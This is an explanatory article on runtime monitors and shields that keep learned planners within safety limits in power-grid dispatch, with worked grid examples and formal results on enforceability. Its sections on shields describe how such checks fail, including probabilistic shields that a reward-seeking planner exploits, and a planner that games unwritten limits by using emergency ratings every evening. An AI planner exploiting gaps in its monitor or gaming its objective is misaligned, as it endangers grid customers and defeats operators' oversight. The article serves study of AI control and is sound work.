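# Runtime enforcement of safety properties for learned planners in critical infrastructure

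## Grid dispatch and the planners, controllers and monitors in it

Runtime enforcement keeps an automated system within stated limits while it runs. A component called a monitor sits between the part of the system that decides what to do and the equipment that does it. The monitor checks each command before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule, such as a limit on how much power a transmission line may carry. The method appeals to people who run critical infrastructure because the check does not depend on what produced the command, so in principle the same monitor could check commands from a human operator, an optimisation program or a neural network. It is disputed whether this holds for a neural network whose designers wrote down only part of what they wanted from it.

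Electricity grids are a good place to examine the dispute because their operators already express most of their safety rules as numbers and leave many decisions to software. The effects of a mistake can also reach far. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

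### What operators keep within limits

Much of the difficulty of running a grid comes from two physical facts. Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so power stations have to produce it as customers use it. Alternating current also spreads over every available path between generators and customers, so nobody can steer it down a chosen line. Operators therefore control the flow on a line mostly by changing how much each power station produces.

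The grid's frequency, which in North America should stay close to 60 hertz (cycles per second), rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation runs short. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. If frequency drops very low, automatic equipment disconnects whole groups of customers to prevent a general blackout, a measure called load shedding.

Voltage is a more local matter. Motors, transformers and lines need reactive power to sustain their electric and magnetic fields, and reactive power does not travel as far as the power that does useful work. A local shortage lowers the voltage and, in extreme cases, makes it collapse. Voltage that is too high can break down the insulation on equipment and cause dangerous arcs.

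Current heats a line, and a hot line stretches and sags, sometimes far enough to touch a tree and cause a short circuit. Each line therefore has a rating, the most power it can safely carry. Heating takes time, so a line can exceed its continuous rating for a while. Under *Operating Procedure No. 19* (2025), ISO New England, the region's grid operator, uses four thermal ratings for each facility: one continuous, one for 12 hours in summer or 4 in winter, one for 15 minutes and one for 5 minutes. New York's grid operator, NYISO, has normal, four-hour and fifteen-minute ratings in its *Attachment GG*. The last two are emergency ratings and may assume some loss of equipment life.

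Ratings also change with the weather. Line owners have typically based them on conservative assumptions about worst-case air temperature, according to a staff presentation in FERC's *Docket No. RM20-16*. The rule FERC approved in that docket requires ratings that follow the actual temperature more closely. Under the New York text, line owners recalculate such ratings at least every hour from an up-to-date temperature forecast, and leave out the sun's heating at night. The limit that a monitor checks against is therefore partly a forecast. A line's loading ratio is the flow on the line divided by its rated limit, and the line is overloaded when the ratio is above 1.

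Because equipment can fail without warning, operators must do more than keep every loading ratio below 1. They follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component with the remaining lines and generators still within their emergency ratings and stability limits. After such a loss, FERC requires operators to bring the system back within normal limits, and to a condition in which it could withstand the next failure, as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most. A grid can violate the N-1 rule while every gauge looks normal, because the rule concerns a failure that has not happened. For example, two neighbouring lines might each carry a comfortable load, but if one failed, its flow would move to the other and overload it. This protection costs money all the time, because operators leave spare capacity on lines that could carry cheaper power and run more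 expensive plants elsewhere.

### From the day before to a fraction of a second

Grid operators decide a day ahead which plants will run, a step called unit commitment, because a steam plant may need several hours to start producing, while a gas turbine needs only minutes. At PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic United States, engineers and dispatchers check whether the plants that cleared the day-ahead market can meet the expected demand and the reliability requirements. If not, they can schedule more plants.

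The next step is economic dispatch, which repeatedly calculates the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. It uses the plants that unit commitment has made available and usually covers an interval of five to fifteen minutes, according to *Power generation dispatch*, an IEEE reference page. In Texas the interval is five minutes. *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a security analysis that runs before each round. The analysis combines live measurements, a model of the network and a list of possible failures to produce the transmission limits that the dispatch must respect. It also produces shift factors, which express how much a change in each plant's output would increase or reduce the power flow subject to each limit.

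Plants report their operating limits every few seconds. Because a generator cannot change its output instantly, a separate calculation determines how much each one's output could change in the next five minutes. The dispatch program then finds the cheapest combination of outputs within these limits and sends each plant a target.

Demand changes during the five minutes between rounds, so every four seconds ERCOT runs a second program, load frequency control, which adjusts the targets to hold the system at 60 hertz. It divides the adjustment among the participating plants in proportion to the amount each has agreed to provide, regardless of price.

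In regions that trade power with their neighbours, this correction must also account for the trade. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which develops North American reliability standards, includes a worked example. A region has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310, so it is 10 MW short. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz, and the region's share of the correction is 50 MW per 0.1 hertz, so it should produce 5 MW less to correct the frequency. The two errors partly cancel, so the region should produce 5 MW more overall.

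Governors on individual generators act faster still. They sense the local frequency and change the plant's output without instruction from the control room. After the sudden loss of a large power station, governors and the momentum of spinning turbines stop the fall in frequency within seconds. The slower central correction is needed to bring it back to 60 hertz, which takes some minutes.

Protective relays act at the end of this chain. They measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a threshold. Some large customers in Texas sell the grid operator the right to disconnect them this way. When the frequency falls to 59.70 hertz, a relay cuts them off within 30 cycles, or half a second.

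Relays on transmission lines have deliberately loose settings. Under one criterion in the relay standard *PRC-023-6*, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for loading that lasts about four hours. Another criterion uses 115% of the fifteen-minute rating. A line at 1.1 times its normal rating exceeds an operating limit, but a relay with either setting will leave it in service. Relays respond to faults and extreme overloads, while the dispatch and the people who supervise it have to deal with ordinary overloads.

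### Where the planner, the controller and the monitor sit

In this chain, a planner, the component that chooses a course of action, performs unit commitment and economic dispatch. Load frequency control and the governors are controllers, which turn the plan into commands to equipment and correct those commands as measurements arrive. A monitor would check the plan before the controllers carry it out. It would enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, rather than liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

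Today's grids have several safeguards that only partly resemble a monitor. In Texas, security analysis runs before dispatch and shapes its options, so it prevents bad plans but doesn't veto any. At PJM, engineers review the plan and can change it, but they do this a day ahead. Relays act in real time, but they respond to currents and voltages after trouble has reached the equipment. A monitor on dispatch commands would act after the plan is made and before trouble reaches the equipment, and unlike relays, it would have time to simulate what a command would do.

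*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for simulated grids. The monitor simulates the planner's proposed action one step ahead and accepts it if no line's predicted loading ratio, *ρ*, exceeds 1. Otherwise it searches a small list of actions that tend to relieve overloads and, from those that pass the same test, picks the one that changes the proposal least. This replacement is a fallback, the action or backup controller that a monitor uses when it rejects a command. The test simulates the grid only with its present equipment, whereas an N-1 test would repeat the simulation with each component removed in turn.

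The planners and controllers upstream of a monitor can differ greatly, as a single dispatch decision shows. Suppose demand in a city will rise by 30 MW over the next five minutes. A distant hydroelectric plant can supply more power at $15 per megawatt-hour, but only over a line with 12 MW of spare capacity after the N-1 margin is set aside. Power from a gas plant inside the city costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Both plants can increase their output fast enough.

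A symbolic planner searches or optimises over an explicit model, constraints and objective. Here the two increases must add up to 30 MW, the hydro plant can supply at most 12 MW of that, and the objective is to minimise cost. The cheapest answer is 12 MW from the hydro plant and 18 MW from the gas plant, and an engineer can trace it to the line limit. From the same calculation, the engineer can see that one more megawatt of room on the line would save $45 an hour. If the answer looks wrong, the engineer has only a few places to look for the error.

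A learned planner chooses actions using a model trained on data or reward. Malik's is a neural network that takes in line loadings, generator outputs, demand and the layout of the network, and gives each available action a score, which a further step converts into probabilities. Training adjusts the neural network to increase its reward in simulation, where continued operation adds to the reward and overloads and collapses reduce it. Such a planner might also choose 12 and 18, but if it was trained on few evenings like this one, it might instead choose 14 and 16, which is $90 an hour cheaper but puts the line 2 MW over its limit. Nothing inside the neural network corresponds to the number 12, so an engineer cannot look up why it chose as it did. A learned planner is fast, however, and may make good decisions in situations where the explicit optimisation is too slow to run in full. Real control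 rooms have been cautious. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the current uses as forecasting and the detection of odd market prices.

### A two-line example

A grid small enough to work through by hand makes the guarantees easier to compare. It has two areas, A and B. All the demand, a constant 180 MW, is in B, and the cheaper generator is in A. Time runs in five-minute steps.

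| Component | Properties |
|---|---|
| Generator in A | $20 per megawatt-hour, up to 200 MW |
| Generator in B | $50 per megawatt-hour, up to 150 MW |
| Change in output | At most 10 MW per step for each generator |
| Two equal lines from A to B | 100 MW each, or 150 MW each for at most three steps |

Because A has no customers, everything its generator produces crosses to B. The generator in A produces *a* MW and the one in B produces *b* MW, with *a* + *b* = 180. While both lines work, each carries *a*/2. If one fails, the other carries all of *a*. The higher limit of 150 MW represents the fifteen-minute emergency ratings in New York and New England. The example ignores voltage, frequency and line losses, and the planner decides only how much of the 180 MW to take from A at each step.

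### Three positions and what divides them

Views on using learned planners in settings like grid dispatch fall roughly into three camps. The first would put a monitor around any planner, arguing that a sound check on every command makes the system safe regardless of how the planner works. The second would let learned models supply forecasts or suggestions but leave the final decision to a symbolic planner, which issues commands based on constraints and objectives that people can read. The third would keep learned planners advisory and have a human operator decide whether to act on their recommendations.

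Much of the disagreement is about whether the model of the grid is accurate enough. A monitor that simulates the next step can be no more reliable than its simulation, and a symbolic planner depends on its model in the same way. Dispatch software does receive bad data in practice. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the dispatch program, and reported that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

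The camps also differ on whether a safe fallback always exists. A car can usually brake to a stop, but shutting down a grid causes a blackout. Malik's monitor picks a replacement from the actions that pass the test, so it has no replacement if none pass. Because generators change output slowly, whether any action passes can depend on what the planner did 15 minutes earlier.

The hardest disagreement is over whether everything that matters can be written down, as line limits can. ISO New England also instructs its operators to avoid regular cycling between normal and emergency conditions, and NYISO reserves its emergency ratings for infrequent use, without specifying how often that is. A planner rewarded for cutting costs could use those ratings every evening without ever exceeding one. Limiting wear on the equipment would then be an unwritten objective, one that operators care about but that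 is neither in the planner's objective nor among the properties the monitor checks.

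## Which properties can be enforced while a system runs

A monitor may be unable to enforce a requirement even when operators can state it exactly. Suppose a grid operator wants no line to exceed its rating, every overload to end within 15 minutes, every customer who loses power to eventually get it back, and outages to fall fairly on different districts. Only the first two are safety properties, and a monitor that can only block commands cannot guarantee even those.

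### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that most later work builds on. It describes a run of a program, or trace, as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

The four requirements differ in what it would take to prove that the grid had violated them. A property *P* is a safety property if every violation becomes irreparable at some identifiable point. Formally, for every trace σ outside *P* there is a number *i* such that no continuation of the first *i* states of σ belongs to *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that belongs to *P*.

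| Requirement | What would prove it broken | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No line above its rating | One moment of overload | Safety |
| Every overload cleared within 15 minutes | One overload that has lasted longer | Safety |
| All customers eventually restored | No finite stretch of a run | Liveness |
| Outages shared fairly between districts | A pattern across many runs | Not a property of single traces |

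Clearing overloads and restoring customers both require a problem to end, but only the overload rule has a deadline. If the rule is that power must return "eventually", an outage can't show that it has been broken, because a crew might still reconnect a village tomorrow even after a month without power. A rule that power must return within 48 hours would be a safety property, because any longer outage breaks it permanently.

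Many requirements combine safety and liveness, for example "restore every customer without overloading a line on the way". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of a property *P* is the set *S* of all traces whose every finite beginning can be continued into a trace in *P*. The liveness part contains every trace except those that are in *S* but not in *P*, so the two parts overlap in exactly *P*. It is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If a beginning can be continued into *P*, that continuation is in the liveness part; otherwise, all its continuations fall outside *S* and so belong to the liveness part too. Designers can therefore always split a requirement on single traces, give the safety part to a monitor and look for another way to secure the liveness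 part.

### Monitors that halt and monitors that hold back

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can observe only the current run so far, so it must evaluate each run without comparing it to others the program might have produced. It cannot allow a forbidden sequence of steps on the chance that a later step will correct it, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. These monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations show up in a single run after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything later.

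Fair sharing of outages fails this test because it depends on how outages are distributed across runs. If each day is one run, a storm may black out one district and spare the rest, but that day's trace is neither fair nor unfair by itself. Schneider's own example is information flow, since whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have printed if the secret had been different. An operator could substitute a stricter rule that can be checked on one trace, such as treating a whole year as one run and forbidding any planned outage that would leave one district with over ten more hours of outage than another. A monitor could enforce that rule, but it would also block some outages that nobody would call unfair.

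Schneider models the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads each step of the run and halts the program when it has no transition for the next step. For the 15-minute rule in the two-line example, four states are enough. They record whether a line has spent zero, one, two or three consecutive five-minute steps above 100 MW, and the last state has no transition for another overloaded step. This automaton recognises a violation, but halting the dispatch program at that moment would not reduce the load on the line.

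Schneider also recognized that a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. Such a limit is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is measured in program steps instead of seconds, a halting monitor can enforce it. Halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

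Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor more to work with. Their edit automaton can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. They ask two things of it. It must be sound, meaning that whatever comes out satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it leaves acceptable runs as they were. (They allow a version of transparency in which the output need only be equivalent to the original.)

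An edit automaton can delay actions by combining suppression with insertion. It suppresses them while the program continues as though they had taken effect, then inserts them all if the sequence later becomes acceptable. For example, a planner might shift 10 MW of production from generator A to generator B with two commands, one to lower A and one to raise B. Either command alone would unbalance the grid. A halting monitor would have to reject the first command as soon as it arrived, while an edit automaton could hold it until the second arrived and then send both.

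Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable, so the monitor keeps reaching points at which it can release the actions it has held back. Edit automata can enforce every such property, provided that a computer can check whether a finite run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program which does anything must eventually record an audit.

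This extra capability is of little use on a grid. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor cannot hold back an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or one that needs a response from outside, like sending an email. Nearly every dispatch command is such an action. If a monitor holds back an instruction to raise a generator's output by 10 MW, the output stays the same while demand keeps changing, and five minutes later the instruction is out of date. Holding two commands for a fraction of a second to send them together is harmless, but the monitor cannot wait all evening to decide whether to send them.

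A monitor could not enforce eventual restoration even without the physical obstacles. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. If it always opens a new one before closing the last, each is eventually closed, but they are never all closed at once, so the monitor can never safely release the sequence. Similarly, when outages overlap, every customer may eventually get power back even though someone is always waiting. A monitor also could not have suppressed an outage caused by a fallen tree, since the outage is not an action of the system.

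### Events that no monitor can block

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) built this limit into the theory by dividing a system's actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and ones it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a failure.

One of their example rules forbids any login for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. Another requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and this rule is not enforceable. After a request and three ticks, the run is still acceptable, so the monitor has to let it continue, but it cannot block the fourth tick, which breaks the rule. In general, a rule is enforceable when every trace that violates it was already beyond repair at some controllable action, which the monitor could have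 blocked. Again, a computer must be able to tell whether a finite run can still be acceptable, and the empty run must be acceptable. For rules written as finite automata, a program can check enforceability in advance, although the check can require a great deal of computation as the rules grow.

The 15-minute rule has the same form as the delivery rule, with an overload instead of a request and relief instead of a delivery. The simpler rule that no line may exceed its rating is no easier to enforce, because a rise in demand or the failure of a neighbouring line can overload a line.

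Control engineers had faced the same problem 25 years earlier. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, treat a plant as a source of events and add a supervisor that can disable only the controllable ones. Let *K* be the set of finite event sequences that the plant can produce and the designer wants to permit, together with all their prefixes. *K* is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event *u* can follow a sequence *s* in *K*, the sequence *su* is also in *K*. If *K* does not meet this condition, the designer has to permit fewer sequences. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable subset of *K*.

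The 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* describes a machine that can be idle, working or down. If breakdowns are illegal and a supervisor can refuse to start the machine but cannot prevent a breakdown, it can comply only by never letting the machine start. The survey also notes that the time needed to compute a supervisor grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. For example, twenty lines that may each be in or out of service give more than a million combinations.

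Refusing to start is seldom possible on a grid, because customers draw power whether or not anybody has approved a plan. Suppose that in the two-line example one line is out for repair, the other carries its full 100 MW, and demand in B rises by 6 MW instead of staying constant. The governors make each of the two generators supply half of the increase, so the line now carries 103 MW even though the planner has sent no command. A monitor that then rejects every command from the planner will leave the line at 103 MW. Clearing the overload requires lowering the output of the generator in A by 3 MW and raising that of the one in B by the same amount, so a monitor for dispatch must be able to issue commands as well as forbid them.

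In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) studied monitors that must respond at every step. Such a monitor can only pass each event on or replace it immediately; it cannot halt the system, or delay or drop an event. They proved that one exists for a safety property exactly when every state that does not yet violate the property has at least one next step to another such state. If a state has no such step, designers can count it as a violation too and repeat the check. If this process eventually rules out the starting state, no monitor of this kind can enforce the property. Shields depend on similar pruning.

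Enforcement was fast enough in their tests. For a program that simulates a pacemaker and a faulty heart, it raised the average time per step from about 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds. But their condition is too permissive for a grid, because their monitor may edit what the program reads as well as what it sends. Correcting a faulty signal before it reaches a pacemaker program can be useful, but changing the demand figure that a planner reads doesn't change the actual demand. On a grid, a safe command must exist for every change in demand and every failure that the designers consider possible.

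In the two-line example, some states look normal but are dead ends. Suppose both lines are in service and the generator in A produces 150 MW, so each line carries 75 MW, well below its limit. If one line fails, the other carries 150 MW, which is allowed for at most three steps. The generator in A can reduce its output by only 10 MW per step, so after three steps the line still carries 120 MW and has broken its limit, whatever the monitor commands after the failure. The monitor could have prevented the violation only by acting before the failure, while no line was overloaded. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out more generally, in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that enforcement may come too late if it waits until the trace is about to violate its specification.

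### Violations between measurements

So far a trace has been a list of states, but a real grid changes continuously and a monitor measures it only at intervals. If the monitor enforces the 15-minute rule with a measurement every five minutes, an overload might begin just after a clear reading at 12:00 and first be detected at 12:05. If the line is clear again at the 12:20 reading, the overload appears to have lasted 15 minutes, but it may have lasted almost 20.

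Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023) fix this in *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* by checking a stricter rule. Let κ be the longest permitted overload and Δ the time between measurements, with κ greater than Δ, and let *n* be κ/Δ rounded down, minus one. Whenever a measurement shows an overload, at least one of the next *n* measurements must show the line clear. The overload can have begun at most Δ before it was first measured, so it lasts less than *n*Δ + Δ, which is no more than κ. If κ is 15 minutes and Δ is 5 minutes, *n* is 2. An overload first measured at 12:05 must then be gone by 12:15, and because it began after 12:00, it lasted less than 15 minutes.

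The stricter rule also rejects some harmless runs. An overload from 12:04 to 12:16 lasts only 12 minutes but appears in three measurements in a row. More frequent measurements would reduce such false alarms, but they would not fix a flaw in the original rule. Its clock restarts whenever the line is clear for a moment, so a line could alternate between 14 minutes overloaded and one minute clear indefinitely without breaking the rule.

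The repair works because the 15-minute rule tolerates overloads for longer than the gap between measurements. Enforcing a rule against any overload requires an assumption about the physics, because a line might exceed its rating and recover between two readings. For blackouts, Cheng and colleagues assume that each one lasts longer than the sampling interval, so at least one measurement will detect it. For line flows, if the flow cannot rise by more than 5 MW between readings, keeping every reading at least 5 MW below the rating would be enough, although the sudden failure of another line would break that assumption.

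Cheng and colleagues applied their overload rule to a simulated grid on which a reinforcement learning controller could change how the lines were connected. The limit was 10 minutes and the controller acted every five, so they used a stricter rule under which any overload it saw had to be gone at the next measurement. They estimated that the grid satisfied this stricter rule with probability 0.8912. This is a lower bound for the original rule, because a run that fails the stricter version may still satisfy the original. The original rule could still fail in as many as one run in nine, which is far too often for a real control room. The test had no monitor to correct the controller, and they leave building a shield to future work.

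### Enforcement on industrial controllers

The work closest to infrastructure hardware applies the theory to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. In a short, repeating scan cycle, each controller reads the sensors, runs its program and sends commands. Attackers can often alter the program, and malware has already hit the Ukrainian power grid. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, put a separate device between each controller and everything it communicates with. The device runs an edit automaton and has no internet or USB connection.

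An engineer first describes the correct behaviour as a pattern of sensor readings, commands, messages between controllers and clock ticks. An algorithm then turns the pattern into a monitor. In an earlier paper, *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020), the same three researchers report that this takes polynomial time. While the system runs, the monitor lets correct actions through and suppresses incorrect ones. If the controller fails to produce a correct action, the monitor issues one itself. Lanotte and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound and transparent and never causes the controller to deadlock. They assume that a controller finishes its scan cycle in less than half the time allowed, which leaves time for corrections within the cycle.

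For their test, they simulated a water treatment plant, ran the controllers on Raspberry Pi computers and the monitors on separate programmable chips, and infected the controllers with five kinds of malware. A compromised controller is in one way harder to handle than a learned planner, because its malware may be designed to cause damage. Running the monitor on a separate device meets Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to tamper with its monitor.

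The guarantee depends on genuine sensor readings, since Lanotte and colleagues exclude attacks that falsify readings in the sensor or on the network. It also covers only readings, messages and commands, not the water itself. If a pattern requires a pump to start in the same scan cycle as a high reading, the monitor can ensure that the command goes out on time by sending it directly. Whether the tank then overflows depends on the pump and the inflow. Likewise, a monitor on a grid could always order a generator to reduce its output within a minute of an overload, but predicting whether the line will still be overloaded in 15 minutes requires a model of how the generators and lines will respond.

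## The case for enclosing any planner in a monitor: shields

A shield is a monitor with a model of how generators and lines respond, so it can refuse a command long before that command would cause trouble. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a world model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it allows only actions after which the system can stay safe.

The first camp's strongest argument is that shields allow safety and performance to be handled separately. The planner searches for low-cost dispatches, and the shield checks them against the safety properties and the world model. Because only actions the shield allows reach the equipment, the planner can be an uninterpretable neural network, a vendor's proprietary software, or even a program that has been tampered with. Operators can also retrain or replace the planner without redoing the safety proof,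 because the proof doesn't depend on the planner.

### From circuits to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for computer hardware, where a design may be too complex to prove correct. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller might respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, neighbouring lights and the weather, but only three rules are critical. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. An automaton with three states and an error state captures these rules, however complicated the controller is.

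Bloem and colleagues require correctness, so the shield and the design together must always satisfy the rules, and minimum interference, so the shield must change an output only when it has to and as little as possible. A circuit that kept both lights red forever would be correct, but it would interfere constantly. Minimum interference preserves the design's good behaviour that the rules don't cover, such as keeping queues short. Like the monitors of Pinisetty and colleagues, the shield must also correct an output in the same step. Bloem and colleagues suggest that, for certification, engineers could examine the shield alone instead of the whole design.

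*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to planners that learn by trial and error from a reward. Such a planner breaks rules while it is learning, because it has to try actions to find out what they do, so the shield operates from the first step of training. The shield has to look ahead so that it can intervene while a violation is still avoidable. The world model it uses for this can be coarse if it is conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do.

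By 2025, researchers had extended shields to robots and autonomous driving. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview for *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

### Computing the safe region

Könighofer and colleagues describe the computation as a game between the planner and its environment. In each round the planner chooses an action, and the environment then makes any move the world model permits, such as a line failure. The computation assumes the environment always makes the move that is worst for the planner, so the likelihood of each move doesn't affect the result.

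Let δ(*s*, *u*, *e*) be the state that follows *s* when the planner chooses action *u* and the environment chooses move *e*. The computation starts with every state that is not itself unsafe and repeatedly removes states:

*W*₀ = all states that are not unsafe

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = all states *s* in *W*ᵢ that have some action *u* for which δ(*s*, *u*, *e*) is in *W*ᵢ for every *e*

Each round removes the states in which every action lets the environment force an exit from the current set. There are finitely many states and removed states never return, so the process eventually reaches a set *W* from which no more states are removed. This fixed point is the safe region. Every state in *W* has at least one action that keeps the system in *W* whatever the environment does. The shield allows exactly these actions, and since each next state also has one, the system can stay in *W* forever.

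The shield also blocks only actions that it cannot safely allow. If the computation removes a state in round *i*, the environment can force a violation from that state within *i* steps, so an action that risks entering it is dangerous, at least in the model. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

### What the shield allows in the two-line example

In the two-line example, *a* is the power in MW that area A sends to area B. A line may spend at most three consecutive steps above 100 MW, and *a* can change by only 10 MW per step. Suppose the environment's only move is to take one line out of service permanently, and it can do this only once. A state then consists of the number of working lines, the value of *a*, and the number of consecutive steps a line has spent above 100 MW. A state is unsafe if a line carries more than 150 MW or is in its fourth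 consecutive step above 100 MW.

The removals work backwards from that deadline. If the remaining line is in its third step above 100 MW, the next step must bring it down to 100, so *a* can be at most 110. In the second step it can be at most 120, and in the first, when the other line fails, at most 130. The environment can take out a line after any command, so the fourth round applies the 130 MW limit before a failure too, and a fifth round removes nothing. The shield therefore rejects every command that would set *a* above 130 MW.

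Less thorough checks accept more:

| What the monitor checks | Highest *a* it accepts | Cost per hour | What happens if a line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present flows | 180 MW | $3,600 | The other line carries 180 MW, above even its emergency limit |
| Flows at the moment after a failure | 150 MW | $4,500 | The other line still carries 120 MW after three steps |
| Flows up to three steps after a failure | 130 MW | $5,100 | The other line is down to 100 MW after three steps |

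Malik's monitor, which simulates one step with the present equipment, would accept 180 MW here. The limit is 130 MW because the generators can shift only 30 MW of production in the time available. Respecting this limit costs $1,500 an hour more than the cheapest dispatch, and no planner can avoid that cost without breaking the safety property in some run the model permits.

The planner's freedom depends on the state. At 130 MW with both lines working, it may choose any value from 120 to 130 MW. If a line then fails, the only action left is to lower A's output by the full 10 MW, three times in a row, so the shield effectively controls the grid for 15 minutes.

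### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the planner chooses. A pre-shield gives the planner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the planner choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe, and each replacement is called an intervention.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the planner, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms can. A post-shield fits almost any planner because it overwrites the command, but it can mislead a planner that is still learning. Suppose the planner in the two-line example is at 130 MW and proposes 140, and the shield sends 130 instead. If the training program credits the resulting reward to 140, the planner learns that 140 works well and keeps proposing it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward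 to the action that was carried out. They also suggest replacing an unsafe action with a similar safe one, so that the shield disturbs exploration less.

Either kind of shield should be permissive, meaning that it leaves safe actions alone. Permissiveness matters for learning as well as for cost. An overly strict shield may keep the planner from finding the best course of action, and some experience of unsafe states can help it generalise. On the other hand, shielding the planner from disasters during training leaves it more time to learn the actual task.

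The 2025 overview demonstrates these effects with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a small grid. In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace, and the shield assumes that it is trying to collide. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never collided and learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. Much of the shielded learner's advantage came from the world model, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task and the shield already handled it.

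In the second demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell, and the shields allowed a collision risk of 0, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The unshielded learner settled on the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With no risk allowed, the learner went all the way around and earned less reward. The two shields that allowed some risk let it fly between the buildings, but slightly farther from them. It learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. However, allowing some risk changes what the shield can guarantee.

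### When some risk is unavoidable

Sometimes the game has no solution. If both lines in the two-line example could fail together, B would need 180 MW from a generator that can produce only 150. Every state would be eliminated, so no shield would exist. Grid operators avoid this with the N-1 rule, which in effect limits the environment to one failure at a time. Another approach is to assign a probability to each of the environment's moves and accept a small chance of violation.

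Könighofer and colleagues define a probabilistic shield that allows an action if some choice of later actions would keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps at or below ε. They limit the number of steps because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if the planner takes it often enough. On a grid with five-minute steps, a one-in-a-million risk at every step adds up to about 10% in a year.

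This definition has a flaw, which the same article illustrates with an example of four steps and two actions. Action A is harmless, while action B leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 10%, so the planner should take B at most once. At each step, however, the shield counts only the risk from that step onward. If the planner takes B now and A from then on, that risk is 10%, so the shield allows B. The same calculation allows B at every later step, and a planner that takes B all four times has a failure probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

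The flaw can be severe in practice. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests a common type of probabilistic shield, which blocks actions that raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount. In one problem, a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, and the limit on the probability of failure was 1%. The shield allowed every action chosen by a reward-seeking planner, and the planner failed with probability 47.9%.

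Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can fix this without giving something up. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two states, each with a harmless action and one that always causes failure, and the total probability of failure may be at most one half. A planner that takes the bad action after only one of the two outcomes is acceptable, but a planner that takes it after both always fails. When the planner chooses the bad action after heads, the shield can't observe what it would have done after tails. If the shield blocks the bad action in either state, it interferes with an acceptable planner. If it allows the action in both, it also allows the planner that always fails. Shields that permit no risk avoid the problem because they can check each state separately.

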